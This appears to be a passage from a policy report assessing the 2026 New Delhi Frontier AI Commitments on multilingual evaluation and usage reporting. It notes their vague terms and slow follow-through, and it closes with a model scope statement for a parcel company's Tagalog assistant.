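The Asia Group's summary gives a deadline for the usage information (the next summit, in Geneva in 2027) but none for the language evaluations. In a transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the minister who presented the pledges named no languages, measures of success or body to check progress. A company could therefore add one benchmark in one language and say it had kept its promise.

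Reactions were mixed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said the outcome left out many risks that people had discussed at the summit. Bhatia and colleagues call the language pledge an essential first step but fear it could become a box-checking exercise.

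Little has been made public since then. In July, the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in its brief on multilingual evaluation, which contains useful advice but no new test results. Anthropic is building evaluations for Indian languages with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and local nonprofits, covering subjects such as farming and law. But *Anthropic Opens Bengaluru Office to Strengthen Indian Language Capabilities, Partnerships* (Goulart, 2026) reports that the company had announced this work by 17 February, so it can't be a result of the commitments.

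Signatories' product documents show little change. Anthropic's refusal tests covered no more languages in September than in April, and Meta launched Muse without listing any languages. Either company may have done other work that isn't in these documents.

Progress may appear later in reports to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which The Asia Group mentions as one expected channel. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* accepts reports at any time and publishes them, and those received by 1 September 2026 will inform its next review. To judge the language pledge, a reader would want each report to list the languages, the number of tests and the failure rates.

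The usage pledge could help too. If companies broke down their usage figures by language, everyone could see which untested languages people use most, and testers could start with those.

The parcel company can make a more precise promise than the signatories did. It should commit to a date for publishing test results rather than to a launch date, which would pressure staff to pass a weak test. Its scope statement could say: "From 1 March 2027, the assistant will give delivery dates in Tagalog in fixed wording. We will publish our tests of full answers in Tagalog by 1 September 2027, whatever they show. If the results don't meet the claim's limit, we will keep the restricted service and publish a date for the next tests."
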